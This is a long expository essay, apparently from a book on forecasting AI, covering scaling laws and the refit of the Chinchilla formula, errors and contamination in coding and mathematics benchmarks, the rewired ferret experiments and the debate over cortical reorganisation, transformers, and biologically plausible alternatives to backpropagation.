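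Papert (1988) gives the other side in *One AI or Many?*, telling the history as a version of Snow White in which he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill neural networks. He admits that there was "some hostility" behind their research and that they thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks. But he says people read their book, *Perceptrons*, as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had shown much less. More than half of the book, he says, is about surprising things perceptrons can do. He blames a culture in AI where researchers wanted a verdict on each kind of machine, while he and Minsky were asking which tasks each kind is good for.

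Papert's defence works for the theorems but is less convincing for the book as a whole. Readers were wrong to treat the book's verdict on multilayer networks as proved, but Minsky and Papert did print that guess and repeated it two years later.

In the same essay, Papert also predicted that networks would "scale very badly". He discussed a multilayer network that had learned XOR after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle, and asked whether people should be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He warned that the new results all came from toy problems and that no theory showed they would carry over to realistic ones. He was right about the lack of theory, but as Sejnowski describes, the computation needed to train larger networks grew only in proportion to the number of weights, and their performance kept improving.

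Theory also supported the pessimists. Networks in the 1980s had far more weights than ordinary statistical models, and Sejnowski notes that, according to theorems in statistics, they should not have been able to handle new examples after such small training sets. They did so surprisingly well. This did not disprove the theorems, because such results usually state how much data guarantees good performance in the worst case, and a network without that guarantee may still perform well.

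### A formula for prediction error

Researchers eventually answered the question about scale by experiment. Developers judge how well a language model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. A loss of 1.94, for example, means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 14%. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates the loss to the model's size and the amount of training.

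Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase either its size or the amount of text it is trained on. They advised using most of any extra computation to enlarge the model. With ten times the computation, a developer following their advice would make the model about five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text.

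In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and concluded instead that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computation, the model should be about three times larger and train on about three times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and it outperformed larger models.

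Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited text, because nobody can perfectly predict details such as the name of a character in a new story. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from limited model size. A sets how large this extra loss is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for the extra loss from limited text.

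The constants in the published paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is about 1.4 trillion, so:

- extra loss from limited size: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- extra loss from limited text: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

### Correcting the correction

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit. They did not have Hoffmann's data, so they recovered part of it from a figure in the original paper, reading each model's size and training computation from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour. This gave them 240 usable runs, with each loss accurate to about 0.01.

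One warning sign was that Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for how model size should grow with computation between 0.454 and 0.455, which was far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

One mistake was rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, this raises the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The more serious mistake was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best constants. One of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors confirmed this.

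The table shows the prediction for Chinchilla under each set of constants.

| Constants | E | Limited size | Limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The two sets of constants predict similar losses but imply very different ratios of text to model size. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so doubling the model takes about as much extra computation as doubling the text. Under Hoffmann's unrounded constants, doubling the text would cut Chinchilla's loss by about 0.025, compared with 0.018 for doubling the model. A developer who trusted the formula would therefore use more text, and Besiroglu and colleagues find that its optimal ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter.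 Under their own constants, either change cuts the loss by about 0.017, so the optimal ratio is about 20. Hoffmann's team had also got about 20 by comparing training runs more directly, without this formula, so their main conclusion was right even though the formula people quoted for it was wrong.

Later researchers have found more problems in the details, but the ratio has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 of Hoffmann's models from their published designs. With a standard formula, no model matched its reported size, and the largest mismatch was 15.2%. When they refitted the scaling law with different versions of the sizes, they still got about 20 tokens per parameter. They then distorted the sizes on purpose. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the ratio but kept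 it steady as computation grew. Adding the same number to every size did more harm. It affected the smallest models most, so the best ratio rose or fell with scale.

An error of this second sort helps explain why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed. Kaplan's team did not count the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary, which make up a large part of a small model. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an analysis by Pearce and Song in which counting these parameters raised the size exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. This omission contributed to advice that would have produced models too large for their training text.

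The Chinchilla formula is less reliable outside the range of the data used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which model size and the amount of training text interact, as they did in Kaplan's formula, instead of contributing separate terms. Both versions account for more than 99% of the variation in loss on one large set of training runs. But when predicting models larger than those in the fit, the new version's error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. For the most distant predictions, the two errors were nearly equal when the fit used all the runs, but the Chinchilla formula's was about six times larger when the fit used a narrower selection. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects scaling laws with what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well. A close fit to past training runs is therefore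 only moderate evidence about runs a thousand times larger.

### From lower loss to new abilities

We could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. A model could lower its loss by getting better at punctuation and common phrases or by getting better at algebra, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

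Small changes in prediction can also produce large changes in what a model can do. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, will finish the task about 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. Someone who looked only at finished tasks might report that a new ability had appeared suddenly, even though accuracy per step had improved gradually. Loss can also keep falling without any improvement on a task that depends on something absent from the training text.

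The formula also describes only one stage of training, with one kind of text. Besiroglu and colleagues note that other researchers found the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text. The formula leaves out the gains from later stages of training, which often reward correct answers. So the bridge premise from loss to capability needs separate evidence, most obviously from tests of the capability.

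### Errors in the tests

A benchmark tests every system on the same tasks and scores the answers the same way, so researchers don't have to guess a system's capability from its loss. This works only if the tasks are fair and the answer keys are right.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A system receives a description of a fault, changes the code, and passes if the changed program succeeds on automatic tests. Companies competed on it for years. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that its models often failed. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these tasks had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Since OpenAI audited only tasks that its models often failed, the share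 in the rest may be different.

The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This leakage, or contamination, raises scores, whereas faulty tests lower them. A badly written test may reject a programmer's good but unusual solution, while a model that has memorized the original solution will pass. A high score could therefore reflect skill, memory, or both. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it sells models that the benchmark ranked, but Epoch AI also came to rate the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

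Epoch AI has also had to correct its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. In June 2026 it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Very few people can check problems at this level, so it is not surprising that mistakes lasted. Scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable, and some answers marked wrong in early results may have been right.

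Researchers can measure leakage without seeing a model's training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models did as much as 8% worse on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to lose more. Many of the strongest models lost very little, though, so while leakage had inflated some scores, the ability to do school arithmetic was largely real.

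A benchmark without errors or leakage can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many were presented as measures of something broad, such as reasoning or safety, without a clear definition of it or evidence that their tasks represented it. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. If two models score 71% and 73% on 100 questions, the difference could easily be chance, and a ranking based on it would be almost useless to a buyer.

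The bridge premise for a benchmark is that success on its tasks goes with success on the wider job. For SWE-bench Verified, the premise would be that a system that can repair a described fault can also do the rest of a programmer's work, such as deciding what to build and noticing unreported faults. The premise is more plausible when the conclusion is narrow, such as that the system will be useful for repairing faults in similar projects. It can also fail in the other direction, when a system does badly on an artificial test but is very useful in practice.

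### Who is able to check

Finding mistakes in computer science often takes few resources. Besiroglu and colleagues overturned a well-known set of constants using a figure from a published paper and an ordinary fitting program, and Schaeffer and colleagues later reused their code for a different question. Neuroscientists usually need new animals or volunteers to repeat an experiment.

This advantage applies mainly to calculations and to tests on models that anyone can run. Repeating Hoffmann's experiment from the beginning would mean training hundreds of models, which few organisations can afford. Even Besiroglu's team relied on one of the original authors to explain what had gone wrong in the fitting.

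Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights and usually the training data private. Outsiders can send questions to such a model and score the replies, but they can't search its training data for the benchmark or examine how it reached an answer. The company may also change or withdraw the model, and then outsiders can't repeat the test. New, unpublished questions help with leakage, but outsiders still can't verify how much computation or text a closed model used, which they need to know to check whether it follows a scaling law.

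## One learning algorithm for the whole cortex: the rewired ferrets

The areas of the cortex do very different jobs, yet they look alike under a microscope. Most have six layers, with similar types of cell and similar connections between the layers. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that they look alike because they all run the same basic procedure. On this view, an area is visual or auditory mostly because of what it connects to, though Mountcastle accepted that genes lay down many of those connections.

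His proposal is about brains. It becomes a sufficiency argument about AI only if one adds that a machine running the cortex's procedure would learn what the cortex learns. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who had designed handheld computers, popularized this argument in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). Andrew Ng, who worked on deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) at Google and Stanford, taught a version of it in his online machine learning course, citing an experiment on ferrets as evidence that the brain might use one learning algorithm. Jacob Cannell goes further in his essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He argues that evolution supplied the learning machinery, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits, and that people learn nearly everything else. He also argues that large artificial networks could reach human level in much the same way.

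The argument is attractive because it makes the problem look smaller. If sight, hearing and language each needed a separate method, AI researchers might have to discover dozens. But even if Mountcastle was right, his proposal doesn't specify the learning procedure, so nobody could copy it into a machine. It is closer to an argument that some general learning procedure is possible and that researchers might do well to look for one.

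### Sending signals from the eye to the auditory cortex

The best-known evidence comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an ordinary ferret, some fibres from the eye run to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, where a visual relay passes their signals to the primary visual cortex. Others run to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Signals from the ear reach the primary auditory cortex through a different relay in the thalamus.

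Sur's team operated on ferrets one day after birth. They destroyed the superior colliculus, which left many fibres from the eye without a target, and cut the fibres that carry signals from the ear to the auditory relay. Fibres from the eye then grew into the vacant relay. The team left the relay's connection to the auditory cortex intact, so signals from the eye reached that cortex by its usual route as it developed. The method grew out of earlier operations on newborn hamsters. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that the timing matters because fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex at birth, so the new signals can influence how it develops.

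Many cells in ordinary visual cortex respond best to an edge at a particular angle or to movement in a particular direction. Roe, Pallas and colleagues recorded from single cells in the rewired auditory cortex and found these preferences there too, about as strong as in visual cortex and in similar proportions of cells (*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, 1992). But the rewired cells responded more weakly, each covered a larger part of the visual field, and they reacted more slowly when the researchers stimulated their inputs electrically.

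Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared six rewired ferrets with 11 ordinary ones. They showed some of the animals stripes at different angles and filmed the exposed cortex, because active tissue reflects light slightly differently. In ordinary visual cortex, cells that prefer the same angle sit together, and these groups form an orderly map with "pinwheels", points where the groups for all the angles meet. The rewired auditory cortex also had a map, but it was cruder, with about 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, and its groups were larger and less regularly spaced. Individual cells, however, were as sharply tuned as those in visual cortex.

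The connections within the cortex had changed too. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot in ordinary auditory cortex, it labelled about four clusters of connected cells. In visual cortex and in the rewired auditory cortex, it labelled about 12. Nobody had operated on the cortex itself, so the new input is the obvious cause. But the auditory relay kept its normal arrangement of cells, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*.

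It is hard to know how much of the crudeness comes from the auditory cortex. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the rerouted fibres come from a different class of cell in the eye than those that supply visual cortex. These cells generally cover larger areas and send slower signals, which could explain some of what Roe and colleagues found. The number of animals is small, but the differences are large and appear across several methods, so the basic finding is well supported.

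### Testing what the ferrets could see

To test whether the rest of a ferret's brain could use the map in its rewired cortex, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired ferrets on only one side of the brain and trained them to report what they perceived. According to Bioprocess Online (2000), the ferrets found a reward on one side after a light and on the other side after a sound. The researchers then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets went to the side for lights, although they should have gone to the side for sounds if activity in auditory cortex always seemed like sound to them.

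The researchers also destroyed parts of the brain to find out which pathway the ferrets used. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reproduce the scores of one ferret. Destroying the normal visual relay made no significant difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex as well greatly reduced the ferret's response to lights and left its response to sounds intact. This is controlled perturbation, the strongest kind of evidence ranked earlier, and it shows that the ferret was using the rewired cortex to respond to lights.

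The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, but they could not resolve stripes as fine as normal vision can. Sur told Reuters that in people, other areas could take over from a damaged visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice", Bioprocess Online reported.

### Abilities the cortex already had

Makin and Krakauer accept these results but disagree with the many neuroscientists who describe them as reorganisation, in which a piece of cortex takes on a new role unrelated to its old one. They conclude that reorganisation in this sense does not exist, even early in life. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input (or, in motor cortex, produces a new kind of output), it performs a computation that it doesn't perform in an ordinary animal, and both changes matter to behaviour.

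The surgeons gave the ferrets' auditory cortex a new input, and the map of angles looks like a new computation. But the main behavioural test only required a ferret to notice a light, which it could do without distinguishing angles. Makin and Krakauer therefore think the auditory cortex was detecting signals, as it already could, but from a new source. Sur's team had similarly suggested that the primary sensory areas perform much the same operations whichever sense supplies the input.

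The objection to the behavioural test is only partly convincing. Telling coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than noticing a light, and hamsters that had a similar operation learned to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones.

Makin and Krakauer's explanation is also consistent with much of Mountcastle's view. If auditory cortex can process visual signals because it already works much like visual cortex, then at least these two areas share a procedure. Makin and Krakauer deny the stronger claim that any piece of cortex can take on any job. They point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the surgeons had sent the visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure and is involved in planning and decisions. This gap matters for AI because a sufficiency argument about human-level intelligence has to cover planning as well as sight and hearing.

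There is also direct evidence that ordinary auditory cortex has some visual ability. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15% to 20% of neurons in the primary auditory areas of ferrets are sensitive to visual stimuli, as are about half or more in higher areas. However, Sharma and colleagues detected no visual signal when they filmed the auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets. Their method averages over many cells, so the responses were probably too sparse or too weak to detect. The rewired cortex may have started with some visual ability, but the new input clearly added a lot to it.

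### Deaf cats

The ferret experiment shows what cortex can do after surgery that would never happen in nature. Deaf cats are a more natural test, because their auditory cortex loses its usual input and nobody reroutes another input into it. Makin and Krakauer rely heavily on evidence from these cats.

Stephen Lomber and colleagues compared three deaf cats with three hearing cats on a range of visual tasks. The deaf cats did better on only two, locating things at the far edge of vision and detecting movement. The researchers then temporarily switched off small areas of auditory cortex by cooling them. Two of these areas are normally involved in locating sounds. Cooling one removed the deaf cats' advantage at locating things by sight, and cooling the other removed their advantage at detecting movement. Neither treatment made the hearing cats' vision worse.

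A second experiment used three cats that had lost their hearing eight days after birth. When the researchers cooled a third area involved in locating sounds, on one side of the brain, the cats almost completely failed to locate things by sight on the opposite side. The same cooling made hearing cats fail to locate sounds. The area seems to have still been used for locating things in the deaf cats, but by sight instead of hearing. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision, while cooling a visual area left both deaf and hearing cats unable to locate things by sight, so the auditory cortex had not become a substitute for the visual cortex.

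Makin and Krakauer conclude that the brain's existing structure limits what each area can do. Each experiment used only three cats, but the effects were large, and cooling let the researchers test the same animal with and without the area active. If Cannell's picture implies that cortex is interchangeable, the result counts against it. The result is less of a problem for Mountcastle, who held that an area's role depends on its connections. A deaf cat still has most of the connections that made the area good at locating things, so the area might keep the same job even if cortex is uniform.

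### Before and after an amputation

Some of the most famous claims about reorganisation come from studies of adults who lost part of the body. In experiments on monkeys in the 1980s, researchers removed a finger, and the cortex that had responded to it began to respond to the neighbouring fingers. When researchers cut a nerve that carries feeling from part of the palm side of the hand, the cortex it had served began to respond to touch on the back of the hand. Makin and Krakauer note that most of this change appeared immediately. New connections could not have grown so quickly, so that cortex must already have had some input from the back of the hand.

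The usual way of drawing these maps can also create the effect. Suppose a spot in the cortex responds with strength 10 to the index finger and 6 to the middle finger. The researcher labels it "index" because that response is strongest. If the researcher leaves out the index finger, the label changes to "middle", although nothing in the brain has changed. Makin and Krakauer describe a human study that found this. Numbing one finger made its neighbours seem to take over its area of cortex, but so did comparing only the other four fingers in scans taken before the anaesthetic.

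*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans of three adults before and after surgeons amputated an arm. Most earlier studies had compared amputees with other people, which cannot show whether a particular person's map of the body has changed. The participants moved their fingers before the operation and afterwards tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand, which all three could still feel. The researchers trained a program to tell the fingers apart on the earlier scans, then tested it on the later ones. It was right about 90% of the time for one person after six months and another after 18 months, and 67% of the time for the third after five years. The area for the lips did not spread into the area for the hand.

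Makin co-authored this study, so it isn't an independent check on her position, and three people is a very small sample. But the design is much better than a comparison between different people, and a group of 26 people who had lost an arm long before showed similar maps. The study is strong evidence against large-scale takeover of this area in adults, but much weaker evidence about newborn animals. The brain could learn its body map by a general procedure in early life and keep the map afterwards.

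Schone and colleagues report that some defenders of plasticity think preservation and reorganisation can coexist, so that the map of a missing hand survives while other parts of the body gain influence over the same tissue. They also acknowledge that other studies have found remapping in children. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny holds that areas of human cortex are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning each could take on many unrelated functions. One finding that supports her view is that magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex of blind people doubled their errors in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer reply that such stimulation spreads beyond its target, and that the areas involved may handle touch in sighted people too.

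This dispute is partly about how different a role must be to count as new. Makin and Krakauer argue that it is also substantive, because reorganisation would mean that the cortex is much less specialised than neuroscientists have traditionally thought. They seem to be right about the adult cases. Nobody has settled the question for early life, which matters most to an argument about learning.

### Looking alike and working alike

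The dispute over reorganisation leaves open whether the cortex repeats a single circuit. Marcus, with the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the computer scientist Thomas Dean, reviewed the question in *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014). They found no consensus that such a circuit exists, either in its anatomy or in its function. They suggested instead that the cortex has a range of basic operations, a little like a microprocessor's instructions, which different areas combine in different ways.

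Similar appearance is weak evidence for a similar procedure. The chip that Jonas and Kording studied has only one physical kind of transistor, yet some of its transistors add numbers and others decode instructions. Makin and Krakauer note that mature areas of the cortex do differ in their molecules, tissue structure and connections. These differences might be minor adjustments to one procedure or signs of several, and we can't tell which by looking at the tissue.

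Areas could also share a learning rule, meaning a rule for changing their connections, and still perform different computations once they have learned. This version of the one-algorithm claim matters most for AI. The ferret experiments show that experience shapes a sensory area, but they don't identify the learning rule involved.

### One architecture for text, images and sound

Computer scientists can test the prediction about machines directly. If a general-purpose learning system is possible, one design should be able to learn from very different kinds of data without engineers inventing a new method for each. The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text, comes close to doing this.

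A transformer works on a sequence of pieces, each of which the system represents as a list of numbers. For text, a piece is a token. For an image it can be a small square of pixels, and for sound a short slice of a recording. In each layer, every piece gathers information from the others, in a step called attention:

new list for piece i = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are lists of numbers calculated from the pieces, and aᵢ₁ to aᵢₙ are proportions, adding up to 1, that determine how much piece i takes from each of the others. The network recalculates these proportions for every input. A small network then processes each result, and the next layer repeats these steps. The formula is the same whether the pieces came from a sentence, a photograph or a voice.

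Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this on images in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels became a sequence of 196 pieces, and fed the sequence to a nearly standard transformer. It did slightly worse than networks designed for vision when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on between 14 million and 300 million. Large amounts of data took the place of most of the knowledge about images that engineers had built into the specialised networks. Other researchers have trained transformers to recognise speech, and some current models handle text, images and sound in a single network.

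Transformers have learned from text, images and sound, which is strong evidence that general-purpose learning works across these kinds of data. This evidence doesn't depend on a premise linking brains to machines, so it would hold even if Mountcastle were completely wrong about the cortex. People who used his idea to predict that simple, general methods would achieve a lot made a good prediction. Hawkins also expected engineers to need a theory of how the cortex works first, but they built transformers without one.

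The evidence is limited because engineers still choose how to divide each kind of data into pieces, and they often train separate networks for separate purposes. A shared architecture also differs from a shared learning algorithm. Developers train transformers with backpropagation, which they had already used to train other designs on images, speech and text, so the case for a general learning method extends beyond transformers. Success with three kinds of data doesn't show that the same approach will learn everything people can learn, or learn it from as little experience.

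The success of transformers doesn't confirm Mountcastle's proposal, because a machine can do a task by a different method from the brain's, just as planes can fly with propellers and birds fly without them. A transformer applies exactly the same weights to every piece of its input, whereas two patches of cortex have separate synapses and no known way to keep them identical. Researchers also dispute whether the cortex could carry out anything like backpropagation.

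Transformers remove one reason for doubting Mountcastle. Before they and other neural networks succeeded, it was reasonable to think that no single method could learn such different things, and so that the cortex couldn't be using one. But their success is only slightly more likely if he was right than if he was wrong. Suppose someone gave his proposal a 50% chance of being right, and gave a general architecture a 90% chance of succeeding if he was right and a 60% chance if he was wrong. After seeing one succeed, they should raise their estimate for his proposal to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. These numbers are invented, but any similar set would give a small increase.

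## The objection that brains cannot use backpropagation

Developers train almost all modern neural networks with backpropagation, and many neuroscientists think brains can't learn this way. Some people have taken this as a reason to doubt the networks. *backstory of backpropagation* traces the method's mathematics to control theory, which engineers in the 1950s used for problems such as steering rockets. Several people later rediscovered the method independently, and it became popular for neural networks after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986.

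### Why an early connection depends on a later one

The objection is easiest to see in a small network with two connections in a row. The network multiplies the input, x, by a first weight, w₁, to get the activity of a middle unit, h, then multiplies h by a second weight, w₂, to get the output. Suppose x is 1, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2, and the output should be 2.

- middle unit: h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- output: 2 × 0.5 = 1
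- error: 2 − 1 = 1

Backpropagation changes the first weight in proportion to how much that weight affects the error:

change in w₁ ∝ error × w₂ × x

Here that is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, so w₁ should go up. A step of a tenth of this amount raises w₁ from 0.5 to 0.7. With w₂ held fixed, the output improves from 1 to 1.4.

Now suppose w₂ is −2 and everything else starts the same. The output is −1 and the error is 3. The formula gives 3 × (−2) × 1 = −6, so w₁ should go down, because raising it would make the output worse. A step of the same kind takes w₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, and the output improves from −1 to 0.2.

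In both cases, the middle unit had the same input and activity, and the output was too low. Only w₂ differed, yet the correct change to w₁ reversed direction. So any signal that correctly sets the direction of that change has to depend on w₂. Adjusting w₂ itself is easier, because its change is proportional to error × h, and both are available where the connection meets the output.

A computer program can read w₂ from memory. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a synapse onto another neuron, and chemical synapses pass signals in only one direction, as *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) points out. A separate return path could carry the errors back, but its synapses would need the same strengths as the forward ones, and nobody knows of a mechanism that would copy them. This is the weight transport problem, which *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*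 (2019) credits to Stephen Grossberg in 1987.

### What Crick concluded

The best-known critic was Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) granted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties but complained that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects." He thought the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation, partly because, as Betti and Gori (2019) describe in *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible*, error signals would apparently have to travel quickly back along each axon from its synapses. Axons normally carry spikes toward the synapses.

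*The brain as a blueprint* (2025) adds three difficulties: backpropagation calculates exact gradients (the precise effect of each weight on the error), bases every error signal on the output of the whole network, and keeps learning separate from use. A network runs forward to produce an answer and then backward to learn from it, while an animal seems to learn as it goes. Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, also says in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* that no teacher in the brain tells each neuron in the motor cortex whether it should be on or off.

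Weight transport is the most serious of these objections, because it follows from simple arithmetic and a well-established fact about synapses. The demand for exact gradients matters less, since an approximate gradient can still reduce the error. The missing teacher is also a less serious problem. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and the text itself contains the right answer. Similarly, an animal that predicts what it is about to see could get the right answer from its eyes a moment later.

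Crick concluded from all this that artificial networks are poor models of the brain, which is a different claim from saying they are a poor route to AI. He complained that the networks had seemed to promise a new way of understanding the brain and mostly did not deliver it. In a 1993 interview, Web of Stories' *Interest in the brain generates many questionable theories*, he criticised physicists and computer scientists for inventing theories of the brain without caring how anyone would test them. But he also said that ideas from brain-like parallel computing were "likely to be more and more useful," while warning that nobody could be sure. He probably meant useful for understanding brains, so this is not a prediction about AI.

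Many neuroscientists shared his standard. The National Academy of Sciences' *Science at the Frontier* (1992) describes faithfulness to biology as a long-standing "flashpoint" in debates over neural networks. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) says that interest in looking for backpropagation in the brain fell considerably because of criticisms like Crick's, until the success of neural networks in the 2010s revived it.

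### Learning from random feedback

Theorists have replied by looking for methods that work about as well as backpropagation without requiring anything impossible of neurons. The most surprising reply came from Timothy Lillicrap, who later co-wrote the defence of the brain as a computer described earlier. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, sent the errors back through a fixed set of random weights. In the two-weight chain, their rule is:

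change in w₁ ∝ error × B × x

B is a feedback weight that never changes and does not depend on w₂. In the version of the chain where w₂ starts at −2, setting B to 1 gives the teaching signal the wrong sign. As a result, w₁ goes up when it should go down, and the output at first gets worse, falling from −1 to about −1.7. But a larger w₁ makes the middle unit more active, and the usual rule for the second weight (error × h) keeps pushing w₂ upward until it becomes positive. If the steps are small, the chain settles with w₁ at about 2.43 and w₂ at about 0.82, which gives the correct output of 2. Because w₂ now has the same sign as B, the teaching signal pushes w₁ in the right direction. Lillicrap and colleagues called the method feedback alignment.

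In a larger network, one can think of the signals to all the middle units as a single arrow. Feedback alignment works if its arrow is, on average, within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would produce. In simulations, the angle began at about 90 degrees, so the random feedback was useless at first, and then shrank as the forward weights changed. In the two-weight case, the method reaches a bad solution from some starting points, but starting with weights near zero avoids them.

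Lillicrap and colleagues also used feedback alignment to train a network with 1,000 middle units on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It misclassified 2.1% of new images, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. When they randomly removed half the connections from both the forward and return paths, feedback alignment still had an error rate of 2.4%. The small lead over backpropagation doesn't mean much, since they chose the settings by hand and the task is easy.

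*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* cites work by Bartunov and colleagues in 2018 in which feedback alignment and similar schemes broke down in deep networks. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) also say that feedback alignment performs poorly on hard visual tasks, but they found that letting the return path learn its weights fixes most of the problem. One of their two methods adapts a 1994 proposal by Kolen and Pollack. Each forward synapse and its partner on the return path receive the same adjustments, and both also decay slightly at every step. The adjustments leave the difference between their strengths unchanged and the decay shrinks it, so the synapses come to match without either receiving the other's strength. With a decay of 1% per step, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 500 steps.

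Networks trained this way did almost as well on ImageNet, a large set of photographs used to test image recognition, as networks trained with backpropagation. This result greatly weakens the claim that learning in deep networks requires weight transport, but it does not show that the cortex has such pairs of synapses or gives them the same adjustments.

### Learning without a separate backward pass

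Other proposals address timing, which is a separate objection from weight transport. In Betti and Gori's method, signals take time to cross each layer, so inputs travel forward as one wave while errors travel backward as another. Each connection learns from whichever signals are passing at that moment. The result matches backpropagation exactly only in the middle layer, but it is close elsewhere if the input changes slowly. With ten layers and 10 milliseconds per layer, the input would have to stay nearly constant for about 90 milliseconds, which may be reasonable for watching a slow scene. The method removes the separate phases, but its backward wave still uses the forward weights, so it doesn't solve weight transport.

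Predictive coding is a theory of both perception and learning in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it. The prediction errors pass upward, and each layer adjusts to reduce them using information from its neighbours. Beren Millidge, who worked on the theory at the University of Edinburgh, told Quanta Magazine that a network set up in the right way can get very close to the gradients of backpropagation. The process is slow because the layers have to exchange signals many times for each input. Millidge said that an animal can't wait for 100 rounds when a tiger is leaping at it, but he thinks a rougher answer could come quickly enough to be useful.

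Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and his colleagues proposed equilibrium propagation in 2017. Their network has connections in both directions and settles into a stable state after receiving an input. The method then nudges the output toward the right answer and lets the network settle again. It calculates the gradient from the difference between the two states.

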